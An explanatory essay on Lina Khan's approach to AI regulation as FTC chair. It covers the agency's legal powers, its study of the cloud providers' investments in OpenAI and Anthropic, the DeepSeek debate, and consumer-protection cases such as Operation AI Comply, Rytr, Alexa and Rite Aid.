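# Lina Khan on AI market power, AI lab partnerships and FTC enforcement

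## Lina Khan, the FTC's powers and her 2023 case for regulating AI

Lina Khan is an American legal scholar who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces both competition and consumer protection law, from June 2021 to January 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT about a year and a half into her term. Khan argues that the laws against fraud, price fixing and monopoly already apply to AI, and that the government mainly needs to enforce them. She still holds this view in her latest essay, "There Are Plenty of Laws on the Books to Check the A.I. Giants", which was the subject of an NPR interview, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026).

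Khan worked in antitrust before turning to AI. According to her Columbia Law School faculty profile, *Lina Khan*, she was legal director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group; legal adviser to Rohit Chopra when he sat on the FTC; and counsel to the House antitrust subcommittee, where she helped lead an investigation into digital markets. She joined Columbia's faculty in 2020 and has returned there as an associate professor. In 2026 the law school opened a Center for Law and the Economy under her and Lev Menand, a scholar of money and banking, with several of her former FTC colleagues as fellows. She remains divisive, and an opinion writer in the Washington Examiner's *Lina Khan’s career rehab* (2026) called her chairmanship a "one-woman campaign against American businesses".

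### The Amazon article

In *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2016), written while she was a law student, Khan argued that a company can threaten competition even if customers love it and it keeps prices down. Since the 1970s and 1980s, American antitrust had mostly followed the consumer welfare standard, which judges business conduct mainly by its effect on prices, output and quality for consumers. Amazon looked like a success by that standard, but Khan argued that the standard was flawed because it focuses on short-term results and misses how a company gains power over a market.

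One of her main examples was predatory pricing, in which a company sells below cost until its rivals give up, then raises prices to recover its losses. Courts had come to think this implausible because the losses are certain and the later profits are not. Khan replied that online platforms can sustain losses for a long time because investors reward growth and will wait for profit. Amazon took in $107 billion in 2015, yet its best annual net income had been under 1% of sales, and its shares traded at more than 900 times earnings.

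Her other example was integration across lines of business. Amazon ran a marketplace that other retailers depended on and also competed with those retailers, so it could use the information it gathered from them to compete against them. Khan suggested that the government could either return to older antitrust principles and stop dominant platforms from building such positions, or accept their dominance and regulate them like railways, with a duty to serve everyone on fair terms.

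This way of thinking is called neo-Brandeisian, after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. Its adherents judge concentrated private power by its effects on rivals, workers and democracy as well as on prices. Critics call it "hipster antitrust", a label that Bove (2023), in *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way*, also applied to her. Atkinson and Ward (2023) disputed her case in a journal article, *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform*. Defenders of the older standard usually argue that judges can measure prices and output, whereas a concern for market structure gives them less guidance and may shelter inefficient firms from better ones.

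Khan's 2016 list of Amazon's businesses included cloud computing, the renting out of computing power, as a minor item. A start-up that rents computing power from a company with its own AI products is in much the same position as a retailer on Amazon's marketplace, and Khan applied almost the same argument to both.

### What the FTC can and cannot do

Five commissioners run the FTC, and their main legal tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act. It bans "unfair methods of competition", which covers conduct that harms the competitive process, and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which covers the treatment of consumers. The agency also enforces the Clayton Act, the main US statute on mergers.

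A company engages in deception when it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Unfairness has a three-part test, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1994 and which Antitrust Law Developments' *Civil Government Enforcement* quotes. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

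The test does not mention technology, so the FTC can try to apply it to an algorithm as readily as to a sales contract. Suppose a lender's software turns down qualified applicants from one ethnic group more often than others. The applicants lose access to credit, which is a substantial injury, and they can hardly avoid a model they cannot see. The dispute will then be over the last condition, since the lender will point to cheaper and faster loans for everyone else. FTC guidance from April 2021, just before Khan arrived, took the view that Section 5 covers a credit offer that is neutral on its face but discriminatory in effect. *The Federal Trade Commission and Artificial Intelligence*, published in the National Law Review, called this "a very broad interpretation of the law".

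In a memo about its authority, the FTC (2025) cites its statutory power to investigate the business, conduct and management of companies in commerce. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can also order companies to hand over information for a study of a market. The agency can conduct such a study without accusing anyone, and the study need not lead to a case. Khan's FTC used this power in 2024 to examine the large cloud companies' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter described the power as a way to keep up with a fast-moving market, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

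When the FTC accuses a company, the matter often ends in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company to specific conduct without a trial. The company usually admits no wrongdoing, but the FTC monitors compliance and can seek civil penalties for a breach.

It is harder for the FTC to recover money. In April 2021, two months before Khan took over, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which provides for injunctions, does not let the agency seek refunds or the surrender of profits. A district court had relied on that section to order Scott Tucker, a payday lender, to pay $1.27 billion for deceptive lending, according to Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) says section 13(b) had been the agency's primary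 means of getting money from first-time violators. The remaining route is slower, because the FTC must first win a cease-and-desist order in its own administrative proceedings before it can ask a court for refunds under section 19, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explained in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

The FTC can avoid the detour by writing trade regulation rules, which define particular practices as unfair or deceptive. If a company breaks a rule, the agency can go straight to court for refunds, and for civil penalties if the company did so knowingly. This makes a specific rule much more useful to the FTC than the general wording of Section 5.

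### "We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How."

Khan's essay of that title appeared in the New York Times on May 3, 2023. She started with Web 2.0, the period in the 2000s when social media and user-made content spread. Companies offered free services and then, in a phrase Bove quotes, "monetized through extensive surveillance". A few firms gained power over important services. Khan blamed this partly on officials, who lacked the policies and enforcement to prevent it. MediaPost's *FTC Chair Warns Of Dangers Posed By AI, Calls For Timely Regulation* quotes her as saying the result came "at extraordinary cost to our privacy and security". She thought generative AI had reached a similar early point and officials could still act.

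The analogy is imperfect because Google and Facebook grew from start-ups into giants, while in AI the giants were present from the beginning. By 2023, Google owned the AI lab DeepMind and Microsoft was backing OpenAI. If anything, this strengthens Khan's case, since it leaves even less time before market power becomes entrenched.

She then described the risks, starting with established firms. A handful of companies, she wrote, control the "necessary raw materials" of AI, such as cloud services, computing power and large stores of data, so anyone who wants to compete with them must buy from them. She also expected companies to use AI to set prices, which could help rivals collude to raise prices or let a seller charge each customer a different amount.

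The remaining risks concern consumers more directly. Khan warned of "turbocharging fraud", since generative AI lets scammers write convincing messages at almost no cost. Automated decisions could discriminate against individuals. Developers were also training their systems on huge amounts of data with few checks, which threatened privacy.

Khan looked to lawsuits from before Web 2.0 for a model of what to do. The US government sued the computer maker IBM in 1969, when the company held about 70% of its market, and during the long case IBM began selling its software separately from its machines. Khan credited the change with "trillions of dollars of growth" in the software industry. The government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the 1982 settlement made it give up its local telephone companies. Bove adds a study from the European research network CEPR, which found that telecommunications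 patenting rose 19% between 1981 and 1990, after being flat or falling for a decade.

These cases are good examples of antitrust opening a market, but awkward ones for the FTC. The Justice Department brought both. The IBM case ran for 13 years and called nearly 1,000 witnesses before the government dropped it, so the benefit came from the pressure of the suit, not a judgment. The AT&T case took eight years, and an AI company can release several generations of models in a fraction of that time.

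Khan's remedy was mostly enforcement, rather than a licensing scheme or a new statute. Reuters' *U.S. FTC to enforce law to curb risks of artificial intelligence* (2023) highlighted her central promise that the FTC would apply the laws it already had to AI tools, which are new but "are not exempt from existing rules". She closed by asking whether the United States could lead in technology without accepting "race-to-the-bottom business models and monopolistic control", a passage that IAPP's *Khan* notice quotes. She answered that it could, given the right policy choices.

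### "No AI exemption"

The FTC had taken this position officially eight days earlier, on April 25, 2023, when Khan and the heads of three other federal bodies pledged to apply their existing powers to automated systems. The other three were Rohit Chopra, by then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau; Charlotte Burrows, chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Kristen Clarke, who led the Justice Department's civil rights division.

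Chopra, Clarke and colleagues made their case in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* largely by listing what each agency had already done. The consumer finance bureau had told lenders that a model's complexity or novelty is no defence for breaking credit law. The Justice Department had argued in court that the Fair Housing Act covers software that screens tenants. The employment commission had explained how disability law applies to hiring algorithms. The FTC had warned companies against making unsupported claims about AI and against releasing it before assessing its risks. It had also made some firms destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected. The officials traced unlawful bias to skewed data, to models whose workings even their developers may not understand, and to designers who misjudge where people will use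 their systems.

A note at the end states that the document has no direct legal effect and that no one can enforce it. The document told companies how four officials meant to use their discretion, but their successors could use it differently.

Khan summed this up in the FTC's press release that day, saying there is "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". In March 2024 an audience member asked her when the law should treat the same act differently because the person used AI. She answered that price fixing and fraud are illegal, and that using AI gives no one a "free pass". The FTC later applied the phrase about exemptions to specific conduct, saying that a company that sells access to a model may break the law if it deceives users about how it collects their data or quietly rewrites its terms of service to its own advantage.

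To apply existing law to AI, the FTC needed people who could examine the systems and check whether companies' accounts of their algorithms were true. In February 2023 it set up an Office of Technology, founded and led by its chief technologist, Stephanie Nguyen. The office's engineers and other technical specialists worked with the agency's lawyers on investigations and advised the commissioners on policy.

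President Biden supported this approach in Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, which encouraged the FTC to consider using its existing powers, including rulemaking, to keep AI markets competitive and to protect consumers and workers from harms that AI makes possible. The law firm Mintz (2024) described this as "cover" for the agency to assert its authority. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the FTC's legal powers did not change because the order had not added to them.

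The FTC continued to rely on existing law after the change of party. Koenig (2026), in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*, reported that Khan's successor, Andrew Ferguson, promised Congress he would use the agency's existing authority against deceptive AI claims and AI-assisted fraud. But he told lawmakers that the FTC should not be the overall regulator of AI.

### Where is the gap, and where is the rule?

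In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Organic Folly*, an early reader at the International Center for Law & Economics worried about having missed "both the regulatory issue and the 'here's how' part" of Khan's essay. The essay does largely lack both. Khan listed dangers, but she did not identify one that existing law fails to cover or propose a rule to address it.

Other critics thought she was claiming too much. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Keep the FTC’s Hands off Artificial Intelligence* treated the essay as a warning of the 20-page investigative letter to OpenAI that followed, and accused the agency of trying to insert itself into every corner of the economy. The two complaints can both be right only if Section 5 is already so broad that an ambitious chair needs no further authority. The underlying disagreement between Khan and her critics is about how broad Section 5 is.

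Khan can answer that the lack of a gap is her point. Congress wrote Section 5 in general terms so that it would reach practices no one had thought of yet. Soon after the essay appeared, CIO Dive reported, she warned at a Manhattan bookshop that AI companies were not working in a regulatory vacuum. She had a more concrete version by October 2026, when an interviewer asked her to go through the existing laws that could make a difference (ABC News, *'This Week' Transcript 10-4-26*, 2026). Khan brought up AI systems that hack into other companies' servers, and listed product liability, consumer protection, tort, cybersecurity and public nuisance law. She compared such incidents to cases the FTC had brought, while she was there, against companies with inadequate security.

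That answer works well for fraud, which is the same wrong whether a person or a machine writes the message, but it is less secure for collusion. US law on price fixing requires an agreement, and rivals who agree through software break it just as they would by agreeing in person. It is much less settled whether the law covers two pricing programs that each learn, separately, to keep prices high. A fellow at Khan's center at Columbia is working on "frontier issues in algorithmic collusion".

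The lack of a rule also limited the money the FTC could seek. The digital rights group EFF welcomed Khan's interest in Section 5 because the FTC Act lets the agency write "specific, fit-for-purpose rules" for problems such as privacy and labour rights in AI. After *AMG*, such a rule would have let the FTC go directly to court for refunds, and for penalties against companies that knew they were breaking it. Without one, a company whose AI product broke Section 5 for the first time mostly risked an order to stop and any money it agreed to pay in a settlement.

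## The inquiry into Microsoft, Amazon and Google's deals with OpenAI and Anthropic

Khan's worry about AI markets starts with the AI stack, the layers of the supply chain from chips through cloud computing and models to applications. A company that controls one layer may be able to use it to gain power over the next. Suppose a cloud provider rents computing power to two AI labs, owns shares in one and sells its own model. When chips are scarce, it can serve its own engineers and its partner first, so the other lab may lose even if it has the better model.

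FTC staff made this argument in a June 2023 blog post, "Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns". They named data, skilled staff and computing power as inputs that a few firms might control. Those firms could refuse to sell one product unless the customer also took another, favour their partners over newcomers, buy up young rivals, or charge customers heavily to move their data elsewhere.

The theory's weak point is the cloud provider's motive for turning a lab away. The provider would lose the lab's rent, so it gains only if hurting the lab is worth more than that, perhaps because the lab's product threatens a larger business such as search. Whether this is true depends on facts about particular companies, and the FTC had few of those facts in 2023.

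The inquiry began with cloud computing, on which the FTC asked for public comments in March 2023. Most of the 102 comments it received dealt with competition. According to a summary by FTC staff, commenters objected to software licences that made programs hard to run on a rival's cloud, fees for moving data out, and discounts that required a minimum spend. Some also criticised cloud credits, a form of investment that a start-up can spend only on the investor's services.

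Some of the critics were competitors. CIO Dive reported that Google criticized Microsoft's restrictions on customers who wanted to leave, while Microsoft and Amazon described the market as healthier. By one research firm's count, the three companies held two-thirds of the public cloud market: Amazon about a third, Microsoft 23% and Google 11%. Companies with those shares can still compete hard, and the comments were not enough to establish whether these three did.

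On January 25, 2024, Khan opened the FTC's Tech Summit on AI by announcing a closer look at the cloud companies' investments in AI labs. According to *FTC launches inquiry into artificial intelligence deals such as Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership* (O’Brien, 2024), the agency would examine whether these ties let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access". Khan also gave enforcement principles, which the law firm Paul, Weiss summarised in *FTC Tech Summit Highlights Enforcement Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*. The FTC would ask how a business model shapes a company's incentives, look along the supply chain for the firm actually responsible for a violation, and write more bright-line rules.

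Two weeks later, Khan said she wanted to tackle monopoly "before it becomes fully fledged", as Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024) reported. She was looking for chokepoints at every layer of the AI stack. Acting early avoids the long break-up cases of the IBM era, but regulators then have to act before anyone can show much harm.

### The orders to five companies

On the day of the summit, the FTC sent compulsory orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. It used section 6(b), which lets it study a market without accusing anyone. The three sitting commissioners, all Democrats, voted unanimously for the study.

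The agency needed orders partly because it had not reviewed the deals as mergers. Companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department before certain large acquisitions, but these investments fell outside the rules. *FTC sends subpoenas to Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon amid antitrust concerns* (Nylen, 2024) explained that Microsoft's investment did not amount to control of OpenAI under US law, and that OpenAI was a nonprofit, whose acquisition would not require notice. It also explained that Amazon and Google used convertible notes, debt that turns into shares at the start-up's next funding round and requires no notice until then. Commissioner Slaughter accused the companies of structuring the deals to avoid notification.

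Khan had raised concerns about this gap in 2021, when the FTC published a study of 616 acquisitions that five large technology companies had made over a decade without reporting them. Of these, 94 were above the size threshold. She said the agency might have created loopholes that let deals "fly under the radar".

The FTC gave the companies 45 days to respond. It asked for the contracts and the strategic reasons behind them, and for evidence of each investor's influence over the lab's product launches, prices and staffing. It also requested senior managers' analyses of how the deals would affect competition, and documents from January 2022 onward about exclusivity or privileged access. The companies supplied material until September 2024. Staff published their findings on January 17, 2025, in the last days of Khan's term.

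### What the contracts contain

The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers three partnerships with more than $20 billion of investment in total. The figures below come from public reporting that staff collected.

| Partnership | Investment | Lab's commitment to buy cloud services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
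| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment tied to the last $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The investments gave the cloud providers a share of the labs' future value. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft had a right to OpenAI's profits up to a reported cap of $92 billion. The cloud providers also received a share of the labs' revenue, reportedly including what the labs earned by selling access to their models directly. Some of the companies recognised internally that an investor might eventually buy its lab outright, though others were less enthusiastic about the idea.

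The investors had limited formal control. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until giving it up in 2024, and Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one contract entitled the investor to advance notice of important decisions.

Other terms restricted what a lab could sell and where. OpenAI had used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider since 2019. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the investor's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its direct customers. Such restrictions make it hard for a lab to use its best models to draw customers away from its investor.

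Staff called the remaining feature "circular spending", and Amazon's first deal with Anthropic is a clear example. In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion through notes that convert into shares, and Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. If both sides complete the deal, Amazon gets its $4 billion back as cloud revenue while Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's machines, and Amazon keeps the shares. If the computing costs Amazon, say, $2.5 billion to supply, it has acquired a $4 billion stake for $2.5 billion.

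That sum understates Amazon's cost if its machines are already full. A chip that runs Anthropic's training job cannot serve a customer paying cash, so the true cost is closer to what that customer would have paid. Either way, the investor's risk is modest. One cloud provider noted internally that if its partner lab ran out of money, the provider could resell the infrastructure or use it itself.

Suppliers in many industries finance their customers, which is not unlawful in itself. Such financing matters more here if a lab cannot get the money without also buying computing from the investor. At least one cloud provider said publicly that separate teams had negotiated the investment and the cloud deal. But FTC staff found that several of the companies seemed to treat the two as linked, and one provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

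### Computing, lock-in and inside information

Staff thought the terms might harm competition if a cloud provider that owned part of one lab limited the computing it sold to others. They had good evidence of a shortage. In 2023 one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips in bursts but could not sign long contracts. A provider also complained of "hoarding behavior" by a few large customers with steep discounts. But a company with too few chips would have to ration them even if it owned no shares in any lab. Staff did not find a case of a provider depriving its partner's rivals of computing.

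FTC staff had a similar concern about talent. One company wrote that only a few groups in the world understood how to train a large language model, and staff asked whether the partnerships would concentrate these people in a handful of firms.

Staff also expected labs to find it hard to switch cloud providers. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. Amazon rents out its own AI chips only through its own cloud, and software written for them doesn't work on other chips, so a lab that has built on them must rewrite that software to switch. Still, Anthropic was buying from Amazon and Google at the same time, so an investment did not always tie a lab to one supplier.

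The report's strongest evidence concerns sensitive information. All three cloud providers develop models that may compete with their partners' models, and FTC staff had documents in which the providers discussed what they were learning from the partnerships. One called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" into the infrastructure that AI would need. One saw its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends. At least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models, and one company wrote of the risk that cloud providers would end up "cloning" their partners' research. Khan had described a similar problem as a law student, when she wrote about Amazon and the retailers on its marketplace.

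In exchange, the labs received engineering help, access to the cloud companies' business customers, and computing at discounts that were sometimes much larger than the advertised ones. Staff did not determine whether these benefits outweighed the risks.

FTC staff were not looking for violations of the law and found none. They wrote that the report did not assess anyone's conduct as illegal and that a proper analysis would need evidence from other companies in the market. Khan was bolder in the FTC press release, saying that such partnerships "can create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs", whereas staff had mostly written "could" and "might".

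### The two Republican statements

All five commissioners voted to publish the report, but the two Republicans objected to the chapter on possible harms. Ferguson (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, argued in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that a study of five companies, finished within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even about these partnerships. He advised readers to skip the chapter or treat it "with tremendous skepticism".

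Ferguson was right about the effects on competition. Staff heard from no lab outside the partnerships, so they could not say whether anyone had lost access to computing because of them. His objection is weaker against the material on sensitive information, where staff described what companies had written about their own plans. A market study can also reasonably identify which risks deserve a proper investigation. Ferguson himself wanted the FTC to be a "vigilant competition watchman" and to stop big technology companies from controlling AI labs to blunt a threat, and the FTC can't do that without some idea of where the risks are.

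Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, thought the report described the deals in more detail than anyone had before. She suggested that the FTC might later ask whether contracts between cloud providers and labs restrict free speech in consumer products. The question is fair but more speculative than the concerns she declined to endorse. Staff had documents about spending commitments and shared data, whereas she cited no contract term about speech.

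The disagreement was therefore narrower than the word "dissent" suggests. In *FTC Report On AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, Mackowski, Wise and Liberatore (2025) treat the report and the Republican statements together as a guide to what the new majority would do.

### Inflection, the Justice Department and Europe

While the study was under way, the cloud companies found another way to get a start-up's staff and technology without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired much of the staff of Inflection, an AI lab, and paid to license its technology. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI work. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June, and Google with Character.AI in August. People in the industry call these deals acqui-hires. Like the convertible notes, they can fall outside merger rules that depend on a change of ownership,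 because the staff and technology move but the company is not sold.

The FTC shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, so the two also had to agree on who would investigate which companies. In January 2024 they were still arguing over AI, Nylen reported. The Justice Department had traditionally handled Microsoft, but the FTC had recently handled Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. By June the agencies had reportedly agreed that the Justice Department would investigate the chipmaker Nvidia and the FTC would investigate Microsoft and OpenAI.

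In July 2024 Khan and the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division signed a joint statement on AI competition with their counterparts at the European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. They warned about concentrated control of key inputs and about partnerships that could let large firms steer the market, and they favoured fair dealing, products that work together, and real choice for customers. The statement did not commit any of the agencies to bringing a case. Khan was suspicious of the AI partnerships, but the British authority soon closed its inquiries into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and both of Anthropic's partnerships.

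### DeepSeek and the case for competition

In February 2025, shortly after leaving office, Khan published a New York Times essay, "Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants". DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had just released R1, a model that reportedly cost a fraction of what leading American labs spend. Khan argued that DeepSeek's success undermined big technology companies' claims to the government that progress needs enormous investment and that they need protection from competition to keep America ahead.

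Khan thought a lack of competition had made the American industry vulnerable. Google developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but by her account it made little use of the design until researchers left for other companies. She wrote that large firms seldom want technologies that could "displace or cannibalize their own businesses". By that reasoning, a company that sells computing has little incentive to want models that need less of it.

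This last step is doubtful for Microsoft, Amazon and Google. They run AI in their own products and pay for the computing, and for much of this period they didn't have enough chips to meet demand. A model that needs half the computing lets them serve twice as many people with the same chips. One company in the FTC's study wanted senior engineers to work with its partner on making models run faster.

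In *Earth to Lina Khan*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler rejected nearly all of the essay. He argued that AI was, if anything, too competitive, and that nothing prevented an American company from building a cheap model. He thought US limits on chip exports had probably pushed DeepSeek to be efficient. He saw the researchers who left Google as an example of the market working. He also blamed Khan's hostility to mergers for discouraging start-ups, because founders and investors could no longer count on selling to a larger company, but he gave no figures for this.

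Jamison (2025) argued in *DeepSeek's Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy* that a newcomer had just overcome barriers that Khan's side treated as insurmountable. A commentary published by Brookings, *DeepSeek is not a good reason for Big Tech to become more* (2025), sided with Khan and called for antitrust enforcement and for other sources of start-up funding.

Jamison's objection seriously challenges the theory behind the FTC's study. If a lab can come close to the best models with far less computing, the companies that rent out computing have less power over it. Part of the theory may survive, because Microsoft and OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. A lab that trains this way still depends on another company paying to develop a more expensive model. The Google example is also awkward for Khan, because OpenAI used Microsoft's money to do more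 than anyone else to turn the transformer into a popular product.

### How the partnerships changed

Exclusivity, the most restrictive term in the study, ended in January 2025, when Microsoft agreed to stop being OpenAI's only cloud provider in exchange for a right of first refusal on new capacity. Microsoft gave up that right in a new agreement that October. It kept a stake of about 27% and rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A week later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

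Anthropic also added suppliers. In November 2025 it committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. By then Anthropic was buying computing from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the three cloud companies in the FTC's study, and all three had agreed to invest in it.

FTC staff were too pessimistic about labs becoming stuck with one cloud provider, at least for labs as large as OpenAI and Anthropic. They were right to pay attention to circular spending, which grew far beyond the sums they had examined. A lab that can make Microsoft, Amazon and Google compete for its business has bargaining power, but it still depends on those three companies. A smaller lab may not be able to make them compete.

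Near the end of Khan's term, the FTC opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, covering its cloud business, software licences and AI products. Ferguson continued the investigation after he became chair. Microsoft's rivals had complained to the FTC about its licensing in 2023, and the agency could pursue those complaints without proving anything about OpenAI.

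## Enforcement against deceptive claims, misused data and biased systems

Khan's FTC used consumer protection law against companies that sold or used AI, though it never took the AI partnerships to court. Its best-known effort was Operation AI Comply, five cases it announced together on September 25, 2024.

### Operation AI Comply

The FTC had settled two of the cases and was suing in the other three.

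| Company | What it promised or sold | What the FTC alleged | First result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoNotPay | "The world's first robot lawyer" | It never tested whether its chatbot matched a human lawyer, and it employed no attorneys | $193,000 and a warning to past subscribers |
| Ascend Ecom | AI-assisted online shops earning five figures a month by the second year | Almost no customers earned this, and they lost at least $25 million | A court halted the business and put it under a receiver |
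| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Training for almost $2,000, or a ready-made shop for up to $35,000 | It had no evidence that clients could make $10,000 a month | A court halted the business and put it under a receiver |
| FBA Machine | "Risk-free" shops with AI pricing software | Customers lost more than $15.9 million and rarely saw the promised income | A court halted the business and put it under a receiver |
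| Rytr | A writing assistant that could draft product reviews | It gave subscribers the means to deceive shoppers | A ban on selling review-writing services |

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *FTC Rolls Out Targeted AI Enforcement* says the lawsuits over online shops involved "fairly standard money-making schemes". Ascend's customers paid tens of thousands of dollars for a shop on a site such as Amazon or Walmart, then tens of thousands more for stock. According to the FTC, Ascend threatened to withhold its "guaranteed buyback" from anyone who left a bad review. FBA Machine was the new name of a business whose customers had already sued for refunds. AI was mostly a selling point, and the FTC could have brought nearly the same cases without it. The complaints also alleged breaches of an FTC rule on business opportunities, which let the agency seek refunds in court despite the *AMG* ruling.

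DoNotPay's claims were more directly about what AI could do. It told customers they could "sue for assault without a lawyer", and it offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address. The settlement lets DoNotPay stay in business but requires it to have evidence before claiming its service can replace a professional.

All five commissioners voted for these four cases. The cases support Khan's claim that AI is not exempt from the law, but hardly anyone had disputed that for fraud, so Rytr was a better test of the claim.

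### Rytr and tools that customers can misuse

Rytr's assistant had 43 functions, including ones for writing emails, blog posts and story plots, and one for writing reviews. To get a draft review, a subscriber entered a product name or some keywords and chose a tone. For $29 a month, a subscriber could generate as many reviews as they liked.

Khan and the two other Democrats charged Rytr with deception, for giving its customers the means to deceive others, and with unfairness, for offering a service likely to flood the market with fake reviews. When the FTC finalized the settlement that December, it repeated its main factual point, that the drafts contained specific details the user had never supplied, so anyone who posted one unchanged would almost certainly be posting something false. The complaint said that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 drafts and that the tool had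 little or no legitimate use.

Both Republicans dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, traced the deception charge to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that falsely labelled clothes as wool. The retailers knew the labels were false, but the company was still liable because it had equipped them to mislead shoppers. Ferguson argued that this doctrine normally covers products that are deceptive in themselves and misleading sales material that others pass on. If a product also has honest uses, he argued, the supplier is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. Otherwise, he wrote, the FTC could pursue the makers of pencils and word processors.

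Ferguson had a good precedent from the same year, when the FTC removed a similar provision from its rule against impersonating businesses and government. Commenters had warned that the provision would punish suppliers who had no idea what their customers were doing. The agency then proposed a version covering only suppliers who knew or had reason to know that their products would be used for impersonation. Ferguson also thought the Rytr case threatened free speech, since the tool helped people write.

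Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, focused on the unfairness charge. She considered the injury speculative because the complaint did not identify any draft that anyone had posted. She also saw a benefit in details that the user had not supplied. For example, if a draft review of a dog shampoo mentions shedding, the owner may remember that their dog's shedding got worse and correct the draft to say so. Even if Rytr had broken the law, she thought a total ban on review tools went too far.

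Ferguson conceded that he might have supported the complaint if the tool had no legitimate use. The dissenters have the better argument here, since plenty of people would like help writing an honest review. But the usage figures are harder to dismiss, because few honest customers have 10,000 purchases to review. The FTC might have built a narrower case on those accounts by finding the reviews online and showing that Rytr knew of the volume and kept selling. Such a case could have met Ferguson's own test. Instead, the agency took a position that the law firm Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* describes as aggressive and new.

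Holyoak also objected to using settlements to advance legal theories that a court would probably reject. A small company may settle because a lawsuit costs more than giving up one product, and other companies then treat the settlement as a guide to the law. This is a weakness in Khan's approach, which relied heavily on consent orders.

The Rytr order lasted about a year. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, Ferguson and Mark Meador, by then the only two commissioners, set the order aside with Rytr's consent. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* identifies this as the first FTC action under the plan. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopted the two dissents and concluded that the complaint had not described a violation of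 Section 5.

Fake reviews remained illegal after the reversal. In August 2024, all five commissioners had approved a rule against fake reviews, including those written by AI. The rule lets the FTC seek civil penalties from businesses that knowingly buy or sell them. Because it targets the people who deceive shoppers, it avoids most of the dispute over Rytr.

### Alexa, Rite Aid and orders to delete algorithms

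In May 2023, the Justice Department sued Amazon on the FTC's behalf over Alexa, its voice assistant. By default, Amazon kept recordings of children's voices indefinitely, and it sometimes kept written transcripts after parents had asked it to delete the recordings. Children speak differently from adults, so the recordings were useful for improving Alexa's speech recognition. But the federal rule on children's online privacy forbids companies from keeping a child's data longer than the original purpose for collecting it reasonably requires. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya, joined by Khan, wrote that machine learning was no excuse for breaking the law.

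Amazon denied wrongdoing and paid $25 million, about half an hour of its revenue. It also agreed to delete inactive child accounts and to stop building or improving its products with recordings that parents had asked it to delete. The restriction on recordings probably matters more to an AI company than the fine, because it limits what the company can gain from the data.

The FTC's December 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid concerned facial recognition. Between 2012 and 2020 the company built a database of people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct, often from blurry security footage. Cameras in hundreds of stores compared customers' faces with the database and alerted staff to a match. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never properly tested how often the matches were wrong. One person's entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores within five days. Staff followed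 customers, told them to leave or searched them, including an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas.

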